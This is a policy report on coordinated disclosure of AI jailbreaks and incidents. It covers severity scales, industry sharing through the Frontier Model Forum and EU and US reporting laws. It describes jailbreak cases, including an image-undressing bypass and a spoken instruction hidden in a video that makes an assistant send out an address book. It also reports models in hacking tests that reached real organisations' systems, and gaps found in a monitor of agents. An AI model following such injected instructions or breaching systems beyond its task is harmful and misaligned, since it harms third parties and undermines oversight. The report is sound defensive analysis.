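| Discoverability | Diffusion | CNAS considers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak |
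| Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis | Diffusion covers part of it |
| No separate axis | Depth | CNAS distinguishes a single answer, a long conversation and an agent's extended task |

Depth is a useful addition. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer from a chatbot leaves the user to do the rest of the work, while a jailbreak that lasts through an agent's whole task can get the model to carry out the attack itself. Anthropic would probably count some of this under ease of weaponisation, but a separate axis makes it harder to overlook.

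CNAS doesn't turn its four axes into a numerical score. Two officials could agree on all four descriptions and still disagree about whether to ask for a patch or shut the model down. CNAS lists both as possible responses, along with checking users' identities. It also recommends helping likely targets improve their own security, which software coordinators would recognise as an option.

Its larger proposal is that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, judge its severity and authorise publication. Testing across the industry would supply the evidence that was missing in June. Giving the same offices control over publication is riskier. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, and Manion told the Senate after Meltdown and Spectre that a government may use a flaw for attack instead of defence. CAISI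 belongs to the department that issued the export-control order, so a developer in dispute with that department might not accept CAISI's rating as neutral.

### A bypass for intimate images

Suppose an image generator normally refuses to undress people in photographs, but someone discovers a short phrase that makes it comply. The phrase works for every user and photograph, and by that evening it has spread widely on social media.

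The bypass would be "informational" on the CJS scale, the same level as the tutorial example. The rater assesses capability gain first and stops if it is zero, as it is here, because a fake nude gives a hacker no new way into a computer. Otherwise, the bypass would get the maximum score for ease and discoverability. Breadth is hard to apply because the draft counts types of cyberattack, but a technique that works on any photograph is about as broad as it could be.

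Anthropic never claimed that the scale could do this. It is labeled as a cyber scale, and Claude answers in text. The bypass would also score zero on CVSS, because it doesn't leak or alter stored data or stop a service. A company that used both scales would therefore have no useful rating for a failure like Grok's.

The scale also has no obvious place for a bypass that would let anyone imitate a customer's daughter on the phone, because Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. It can, however, rate an attack delivered through an image. If an altered photograph got Fable 5 to write ransomware, a rater could score the result as if the prompt had been typed.

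Replacing "cyber capability" with "capability" would not be enough. Apps that undress people in photographs existed before Grok's image editor, so a rater who asked only whether the bypass made something new possible might still answer no. Grok's feature did so much damage because it was easy to use, had a huge audience and posted the results publicly.

### What a wider scale would have to measure

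For harms like these, the rater should estimate how much extra harm the bypass causes. Suppose that 10,000 people would use it to make five pictures each, and that a fifth of them would otherwise have used another app:

Extra pictures = 10,000 × 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 40,000

The existence of another app reduces the estimate by a fifth, not to zero. Nobody will know these numbers precisely on the day of a report, but a developer knows how many people use its product and can make a rough guess at the rest.

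A wider scale would also have to cover the harm each picture does, including whether the person is identifiable, whether the picture shows a child, whether the product publishes it automatically, and whether anyone can undo the damage. A company can reverse a fraudulent payment but can't recall a picture that strangers have saved. Raters have to be able to judge all this from a written description, since making the pictures to measure their severity may itself be a crime.

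Reports that affect several developers need a measure of transfer, and an existing score has one. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × output)

Each term is a share between 0 and 1. The first three are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects that the jailbreak affects, and the last reflects how dangerous the output is. Take a jailbreak that works on one vendor in five, one model in ten and half the subjects, with an output score of 0.8:

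10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.15 + 0.24) = 4.55

If the same jailbreak works on every vendor and model, the first two terms rise to 0.25 and 0.15 and the score becomes 7.9. A higher score makes sense for a coordinator, because each extra vendor means another repair and another group of users at risk. But the formula omits how easily an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, and including that factor is the main strength of Anthropic's draft. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists the high-risk harms it covers as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations, and does not include intimate images.

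Separate severity scales whose levels have a common meaning would be more practical than one formula for every harm, because people are unlikely to agree on how many intimate pictures equal one ransomware attack. Level 3 could mean, for example, that the developer replies within a day and a coordinator warns every other developer within a week, whether the harm is a stolen database or a faked photograph. Experts on each kind of harm could then decide what belongs at level 3.

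### Reception and remaining disputes

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping Anthropic draft the scale, but this does not mean they have agreed to use it. Anthropic has invited other developers to join. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was then on hold, had no insight into Anthropic's talks with the White House, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

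In a July article, Resilient Cyber called the four axes a solid foundation but expected the scale to inherit the weaknesses of CVSS. A CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or what a particular company would lose. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can embarrass its owner, while the same jailbreak in an agent that controls live computer systems could shut them down. Resilient Cyber noted that the US government has stopped setting repair deadlines by CVSS score and now uses a decision procedure that accounts for such circumstances. It also doubted that most organisations would adjust the scores themselves, since few did so with CVSS.

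The article's other objection is that customers may not trust a scale that AI developers maintain for rating flaws in their own products. The author would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, which is already developing a severity score for many kinds of AI vulnerabilities. The author has a stake in that project as a founding member. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA, so the two efforts could plausibly merge.

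On 18 June, Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House were also negotiating common benchmarks for future incidents. These included how far someone had bypassed the safeguards, what capabilities that exposed, and the real-world consequences. The process for approving future models was still unfinished by 3 July, according to Axios.

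Anthropic has started to carry out its part of the plan by opening a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity. It did not give response times for the lower severity levels when it announced the plan. It also promised to notify the relevant government offices quickly about significant jailbreaks, but did not promise to notify rival developers whose models might have the same weakness.

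## Sharing between rival developers: the Frontier Model Forum and the Irregular tests

In July 2023 the leading American AI developers promised the White House that they would work towards telling one another about attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Six of them have had a private channel for this since March 2025, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they have published very little about how they use it. In 2026 four of the six had the same problem at the same contractor, a testing company called Irregular. They announced it separately, and Google did so seven weeks after Anthropic.

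### What the companies promised in 2023

Seven companies, including all six of the Forum's present members, made the July commitments. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the seven would work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and "attempts to circumvent safeguards", which include jailbreaks.

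The companies committed to less in the detailed wording. They agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards, and the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about threats. A company could therefore keep its promise by joining a forum, without ever telling a rival about a jailbreak. The commitments also set no deadline for warnings and named nobody to check whether companies gave them.

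A separate commitment on outside testers had a similar gap. It let companies either offer bounties or prizes for reports of weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or add their AI systems to an existing bug bounty. Google has added its AI systems to its existing bug bounty, but that bounty excludes jailbreaks.

Eight more companies signed a revised version that September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* added that any sharing through the forum had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". The reference to contracts gives developers a lot of discretion, because they help write their own contracts. If a developer promises its business customers never to pass on anything it learns from their use of a model, it also limits what it can tell other developers.

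### The Forum's agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum also dates from July 2023. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Experts and lawyers from these companies spent about a year working out what they could tell each other and what legal protection they needed. All the members then signed a voluntary agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025.

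According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members may share three kinds of information:

- **Flaws**, such as jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs altered to mislead a model) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, or acting without human control.

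Only member companies receive the information shared through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company that receives a jailbreak can add it to its tests, use it to improve a filter, or turn it into training examples that teach its own model to refuse. None of the nine uses obviously covers warning a company outside the Forum.

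That restriction matters for jailbreaks that transfer widely. Forum members run five of the eight services in CERT/CC's April 2025 notice. X, Mistral and DeepSeek run the other three, so a warning sent only through the Forum would not have reached them. The Forum has said since February 2026 that it wants to try sharing with other frontier developers.

The agreement also covers a narrow range of subjects. The Forum describes its purpose as managing key risks to national security and public safety, including biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A picture that got a model to explain how to culture a pathogen would clearly qualify. A phrase that got an image editor to undress people in photographs might count as an "exploitable flaw" on a literal reading, but it has little to do with the Forum's stated purpose. xAI, whose image editor had this problem, also isn't a member.

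The Forum defends this narrow scope on practical grounds. Covering only a few subjects lets it bring together the teams that work on them, and people would soon stop reading a channel full of minor reports. This is a good reason to keep intimate images out of a channel meant for reports on biological weapons, but it also supports setting up a second channel for them, which the Forum has not announced.

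### How much members have shared

Almost all the evidence comes from the Forum itself. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks described in Anthropic's publications and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either an honest biologist or an attacker. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

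These statements make it likely that members use the channel, since six companies and their lawyers would probably not let the Forum invent a year of activity. But the statements don't show how well the channel works, because the Forum has not said how many flaws members shared, how many of those affected a second company, or how long repairs took. An annual table of those three figures would let outsiders judge whether membership makes a model safer, without revealing prompts or company secrets.

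The most specific report of sharing concerns a commercial threat. According to a blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays a Bloomberg story from April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are using the Forum to share methods for detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The sourcing is thin, but the account is believable because this sharing serves the companies' own interests as well as safety, since every member loses money when somebody copies its model. Companies have less incentive to share jailbreaks, because the company that warns its rivals does the work and the rivals get most of the benefit.

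### One contractor and four announcements

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, gives AI models targets in a simulated network to test how well they can hack. In spring 2026, a setup mistake left some of these tests connected to the real internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the systems of real organisations.

| Company | How it learned | Public statement | Time between |
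|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, by 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July | 5 August, after a press report | 5 to 9 days |
| Google | Irregular told it at the end of July | 18 September, after a press report | About 7 weeks |

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed a different incident on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company started searching 141,006 old test runs on 23 July and had found all three of its cases by the next day. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and wrote to the affected organisations. It still hadn't reached one of them when it published. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the fault before this review.

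Irregular then warned the other companies within days. OpenAI heard on 29 July, two days after Anthropic's message (OpenAI, 2026). The private half of coordinated disclosure therefore worked well without a formal coordinator, partly because Irregular knew exactly which companies had used the faulty environment. A tester who finds a new jailbreak has no comparable list of companies to warn.

Public disclosure went badly. OpenAI said that Irregular had told it of related incidents at other labs, but named none and gave no number. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta confirmed its case only after the news site The Information had reported it, and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined on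 7 August to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. It had told Google of the problem about a week earlier. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but the only reason it gave was its continuing investigation.

Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. It had notified the authorities but not the public. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said no announcement was necessary because the model had stopped itself each time, so its safety checks had worked as intended. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* adds that Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment, meaning a model pursuing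 something its developer did not intend.

Irregular had closed the fault by then, so Google has a point that the public was in no danger. But Google's reason concerns only how the model behaved. The model had entered three companies' systems before it stopped, and other customers of testing firms had an interest in knowing how that was possible, whichever model was involved.

The staggered announcements also gave the public the wrong idea of the problem. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) observed that four companies losing control of four models would be a story about what AI can do, rather than about managing a supplier with one badly configured test environment. Readers had partly pieced this together in August, when reporters found Irregular behind the first three cases, but Irregular did not confirm that all four were one issue until September.

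Irregular could easily have written a joint notice in the first week of August, saying that one faulty environment had affected four developers, that Irregular had fixed the fault, and that each developer would publish its own account by a set date. Nobody needed an embargo to prepare a patch, and the notice would have given attackers nothing to use. All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account mentions the Forum. Its agreement covers flaws in models, threats to them and their dangerous capabilities, so a contractor's network settings may have fallen outside it.

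OpenAI said afterwards that it would bring together other labs, government institutes and independent evaluators to agree on safer testing, and would set clearer rules on who tells whom about an incident. Irregular is writing a paper on good practice. These plans could prevent the same fault from recurring, but a rule on how a developer and its contractor notify each other doesn't settle when four developers should tell the public.

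### Lawsuits and competition law

In its May brief, the Forum wrote that companies share less when they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or losing out to competitors. The Forum speaks for the developers, so the brief is good evidence of what they worry about. It is weaker evidence that any of these fears has kept a company from sharing a particular warning, and the Forum gives no example.

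The worry about lawsuits comes from the American rule that each side in a case can demand the other's relevant documents. If Microsoft emails Meta about an altered photograph that makes both companies' models give weapons advice, the email proves that both companies knew of the danger from that date. If somebody uses the trick four months later, a victim's lawyer will ask both companies what they did in the meantime.

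A disclosure can quickly draw legal attention. On 3 August 2026, 15 Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve every document related to its July incident and suggested that it might have violated consumer protection laws, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). But they were reacting to a public report that OpenAI's system had broken into another company. A private warning about a jailbreak that has harmed nobody is much less likely to prompt such a request, and nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits kept a developer from giving such a warning.

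Withholding test results protects a company less than its lawyers might hope, because its own records exist either way and courts can punish it for destroying documents once it expects a lawsuit. Sharing the results mainly puts another copy in a rival's files and gives the rival knowledge it must act on.

A 2005 federal law protects American hospitals in a way that would also suit AI developers. Reports that hospitals prepare for a recognised patient safety organisation are privileged, so a plaintiff generally can't obtain them or use them in court, but the patient's original medical records stay available. Congress could similarly protect a developer's notice to a coordinator, while leaving its logs, test results and repair dates open to anyone with a valid claim. Protecting more than the notice would be a mistake, because a company could then hide evidence of a danger from victims by sending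 it to competitors.

The Forum is also concerned that sharing might trigger a formal duty to report to a regulator. It wants sharing and reporting kept separate, so that a company can tell its peers about a near miss without starting a legal process. That is reasonable for a near miss, but it shouldn't become a way to avoid reporting something serious. A simple rule that telling a rival neither creates nor removes a duty to report would prevent that.

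Competition law forbids rivals from making agreements that restrain trade, and regulators become suspicious when competitors exchange private information. The Forum says it designed its channel to comply. In June, the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what security information they may share under competition and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This legal concern is well documented, but there appears to be no public case of a regulator objecting to a shared jailbreak.

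Software companies also worried that sharing information about cyber threats could raise competition concerns. In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement saying that properly designed sharing was unlikely to do so. The information is usually technical, such as the signature of a malicious program, and very different from prices, output or business plans.

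Most red-team findings fit that reasoning. Knowing which picture defeats Claude's safeguards doesn't help OpenAI guess what Anthropic will charge next year. The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, is riskier because a member that warns the others about what its unreleased model can do also tells them something about its next product. An agreement among all the members to delay their releases until everyone had a fix would be riskier still, since customers could see it as competitors jointly holding back supply.

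The 2014 statement doesn't mention AI models, and it doesn't bind courts or foreign regulators. The two agencies could extend it in a page or two to say that jailbreaks, success rates and test methods count as technical threat information. Without waiting for that, the Forum could describe its sharing channel and ask the Justice Department whether it would object. The electricity industry did this in 2000 for its own cybersecurity information exchange, and the department had no objection. Each company should still decide alone how to respond to a warning, and companies should leave prices and launch dates out of their messages.

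Export control is harder to deal with, because some of the developers who need a warning are abroad. An American company could reasonably ask whether it needs a licence to send DeepSeek a detailed account of how to get weapons advice from a model. Meserole asked for guidance on this too. A short warning without the technical details would probably carry less risk, but only the government can say where the limit is.

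### Trade secrets and reputation

Trade secrets are the best-documented obstacle to sharing. The news site The Next Web relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Reuters, as carried by CNA, also reported that the companies fear evaluators working in their offices could take information to competitors.

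Both reports are about outsiders who see a company's internal systems. Sending a jailbreak to a rival exposes much less. To try it on its own model, the rival needs to know the input, the kind of answer it produced and how often it worked, but not how the sender trained its model or built its filters. For most findings, the sender can therefore protect itself by sharing the attack without describing its defences, and by setting a limit on use like the Forum's.

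Some attacks are harder to explain without revealing the product's design. If a picture defeats a filter because of the way the software crops it first, a useful explanation has to describe the cropping. The sender could instead share a test, such as ten harmless pictures with a code word near the edge. Other developers could check whether their filters read all ten, which would tell them whether they have the weakness without revealing how the sender's product works.

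Companies have a reputational reason to delay disclosing a flaw, because the first to admit it gets the headlines while a rival with the same flaw looks safer as long as it says nothing. The Irregular affair fits this pattern. Axios's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had been one of the few labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. Google and Meta both spoke only after journalists had the story. But neither company has said that it was protecting its image, and Google gave another reason, so the motive remains a guess.

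There is better evidence that companies use their disclosures to compare themselves with others. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its July report, then listed four ways its own incidents differed, including that it had found them through its own review and that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out. These differences are real and relevant, but listing them also shows how quickly an account of a safety problem turns into an argument about which company did worse.

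The best remedy is for a coordinator to publish about every company on the same day, as CERT/CC did with its eight services, so that no company gains by going last. The coordinator should describe each company's status in the same terms, such as "affected and fixed" or "affected, no reply", because a blank entry leaves readers to guess. Companies that fix a flaw quickly would have a good result to show, and a few might even want to be listed.

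### Private data and dangerous detail

Developers often find new jailbreaks in what their users type and upload. Sharing the original conversation with other developers could reveal a customer's private information or break a contract. Pictures and recordings are harder to anonymize than text, because a face or voice identifies someone even without a name.

Evidence is mixed on whether protecting other people's data limits what developers share. The 2023 commitments changed between July and September to mention privacy law and contracts, which suggests that someone thought the issue mattered, but the documents don't show who asked for the change. Other people's data clearly limited what Anthropic published from the Irregular tests. It held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and planned to release one with light redactions. It is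 unknown whether customers' data has ever stopped a developer from privately warning a rival.

A developer can usually avoid sharing a customer's data by rebuilding the attack. Its staff open a test account, replace the customer's photograph with one of a volunteer, and check that the jailbreak still works. If it does, they share only the rebuilt version. This should be simple when the attack relies on readable words in the picture. It takes more work when the attack depends on tiny changes to the pixels, because the staff may have to compute those changes again for the new photograph.

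The last obstacle is that a warning can leak. Every company that receives the details of a jailbreak adds people who might pass them on. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking during the embargo, and these chances are independent, then:

Chance of a leak with 5 recipients = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

Chance of a leak with 20 recipients = 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The 2% figure is invented, but the comparison explains why the Forum started with six companies and wants to add others gradually. The Forum has also said that some of its material is too sensitive to publish. Embargoes on software vulnerabilities have failed before, including the one on Meltdown and Spectre. No leak from the Forum's channel appears to have become public, so the danger is plausible but unproven for AI models.

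Developers can limit the spread of a dangerous prompt by sharing the details in stages. The first message would describe the danger but leave out the prompt. With the developers' permission, a coordinator could then run the attack on each one's model and send the full details only to a named engineer at each company whose model failed. This would let more companies take part without all of them receiving the prompt.

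### OpenAI's deadlines and the METR and Redwood review

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved badly, the earliest from October 2025, and announced a process for publishing such cases in future. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks.

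| Track | Deadline for publishing |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number reported |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating. It can also delay details for security or legal reasons, or to meet its responsible disclosure obligations to others. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

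A deadline in days is better than letting a company publish whenever it feels ready. OpenAI published four business days after Irregular's notice, well inside its shortest deadline. If Google had learned of its case on Friday 31 July and followed OpenAI's rules from that day, it would have published by 10 August on the fastest track or by 18 August on the middle one, a month before it did. But the case involved a contractor and three outside companies, so it would probably have gone on the slow track. OpenAI has set no fixed limit for that track, even though it handles the cases that most need coordination.

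The process is also meant for misbehaviour that OpenAI's staff notice in its own models. A jailbreak that also works on other companies' models needs different timing, because Google and Anthropic might still be working on their repairs if OpenAI published the details after six business days. The exception for responsible disclosure allows a delay, but Fried and Sabin mention no step at which OpenAI would tell the other developers. OpenAI could easily add one. Whoever reviews a case would ask whether the same thing might happen to a competitor's model, and if so, OpenAI would privately warn the competitor that day and agree on a publication date.

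That summer OpenAI also let two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could look at internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, but only on the premises, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. According to CNA's report of 22 October, they found several new vulnerabilities.

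OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything OpenAI removed, as they could in some earlier reviews, although they expect more transparency in future. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the patches.

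Much of this secrecy is justified. The reviewers studied the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and a full description of its gaps would help anyone trying to get past it and any competitor trying to copy it. But readers of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed a line of code or an embarrassing conclusion. OpenAI would have lost almost nothing by letting the evaluators state how many passages it had cut and for what general reason. A second short visit to test the patches would have helped the public more than a longer summary.

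Other developers also run and monitor agents, so some of the 61 pages could be useful to them. OpenAI is a member of the Frontier Model Forum and can send the relevant findings to the other five companies under an existing agreement that limits what recipients do with them. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has done so.

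## Reporting duties in European and American law

Developers decide what to tell one another, but the law requires them to report certain events to public authorities. The EU's AI Act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and California's SB 53 already impose such duties, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. These duties apply after something has gone wrong in the real world, so the four laws do not normally require developers to report a weakness known only to a red team.

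### What triggers each duty

| Law | Trigger | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (most powerful general-purpose models) | An incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or another listed serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An "actively exploited vulnerability" or a severe security incident | A national cybersecurity team and the EU agency ENISA | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details |
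| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined largely as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The AI Act's reporting duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The harms the Act lists are death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

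The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. It gives them two days to report the infrastructure cases, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the rest, counted from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it must still report under the Act but isn't bound by those deadlines.

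The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary. For severe incidents, the final report is due within a month.

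ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that the duty extends to open-source software stewards, the organisations that support free software, to the extent that they help develop the product. A foundation that maintains an open-weight model could therefore have to report.

California's law has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

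- theft of or tampering with a model's trained parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

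The last kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025. It covered any critical failure of technical controls that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and the final version largely follows California's.

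### A spoken instruction hidden in a video

Suppose a developer's red team adds a quiet spoken instruction to the soundtrack of a cookery video. When a tester asks the company's assistant to summarise the video, the assistant follows the instruction and sends the tester's address book, which contains invented names, to an outside account. As far as anyone knows, nobody outside the company has used the trick.

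The AI Act doesn't require the developer to report this because none of the harms it lists has occurred. The Code of Practice comes slightly closer to requiring a report, since it lists near misses among the events that may require a company to update the risk report it has filed with the AI Office. That could apply here if the finding undermined the company's case that the model's overall risks were acceptable, but one leaked address book probably wouldn't.

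The CRA's duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities doesn't cover this flaw, although it is a security flaw by any ordinary standard. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it", and a red team working for the developer isn't malicious. According to the Act's preamble, flaws found in good-faith testing "should not be subject to mandatory notification". The developer may still report the flaw voluntarily.

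California's and New York's laws don't apply either, because nobody has died or been injured and the assistant deceived nobody at the company. Even the New York legislature's broader 2025 wording would probably not have covered the finding, because it defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The answers change once a criminal gets hold of the trick:

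| What has happened | AI Act | CRA | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team leaks invented data | No report | No report | No report |
| A criminal steals a customer's real address book | Possibly, as a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | Report within 24 hours | No report |
| A criminal uses stolen passwords to cause lasting damage to a power grid | Report, within two days under the Code | Report within 24 hours | Probably only if the harm is catastrophic |

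The CRA column applies only if the assistant is part of a product the Act covers. A phone app and the servers it depends on would normally qualify, but a chatbot offered only through a website might not. EU data protection law also requires companies to report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours, and that duty could apply even to the first case if the testers had used a real customer's account.

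Most of the multimodal failures that testers and users have found fall below the American reporting thresholds. SB 53 would not have required a report on the sexualised pictures from Grok's image editor unless someone was physically hurt in one of the ways the law lists. European authorities would have a stronger case for requiring a report, because publishing such pictures of real people can breach rules that protect those people's rights.

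### Incidents and findings

Coordinated disclosure deals mostly with findings, which show that an incident could happen, because its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers exploit them. The CRA requires a report on the video trick only after attackers have used it, and by then the embargo has already failed to prevent an attack.

An incident and a finding also differ in how many companies they concern. If a criminal steals an address book through one assistant, the incident concerns that assistant's developer, but the finding may apply to every assistant that processes the audio in videos. Under the four laws, reports go to public authorities, and none of the laws requires the developer to warn a competitor whose product might follow the same spoken command.

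One part of the CRA does apply to findings. From December 2027, a manufacturer that discovers a vulnerability in another party's component will have to tell whoever makes or maintains it, even if nobody has exploited the vulnerability. If a small firm built the assistant on an open-weight model, and the model counts as a component, the firm would have to warn the model's developer. This still falls short of full coordinated disclosure, because the developer need not warn other firms that use the model unless another rule or contract requires it.

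A national team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries, but it can delay doing so on security grounds. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that the EU platform will hold a continuously updated register of dangerous flaws, often before a patch exists. Delaying a report reduces the danger of a leak but leaves some defenders uninformed, the same trade-off Intel made with Meltdown and Spectre.

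### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

The US government relies on voluntary reporting of findings, at least for software. Section 2(d) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June 2026, required the Treasury Secretary to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA (the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity). The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities", check the results, and help prioritize patches.

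The clearinghouse opened on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws. Gold Eagle cannot order companies to fix them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration did not specify who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

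The White House also declined to name the companies taking part. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, confirms in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it is involved, and Anthropic has promised to join.

CISA gave more detail in August. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, describes software that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, the online system CERT/CC uses to handle them. Gold Eagle is therefore mostly a new way to submit reports to CERT/CC, which published the 2025 notice on eight AI services.

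#### Whether it takes flaws in AI models

The "AI" in the clearinghouse's name refers to how people find the flaws. CISA designed Gold Eagle for "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", meaning reports, usually about ordinary software, that people produce with the help of models such as Mythos. The order mentions only software vulnerabilities, and neither the launch announcement nor the published descriptions of CISA's August fact sheet includes an offer to accept jailbreak reports.

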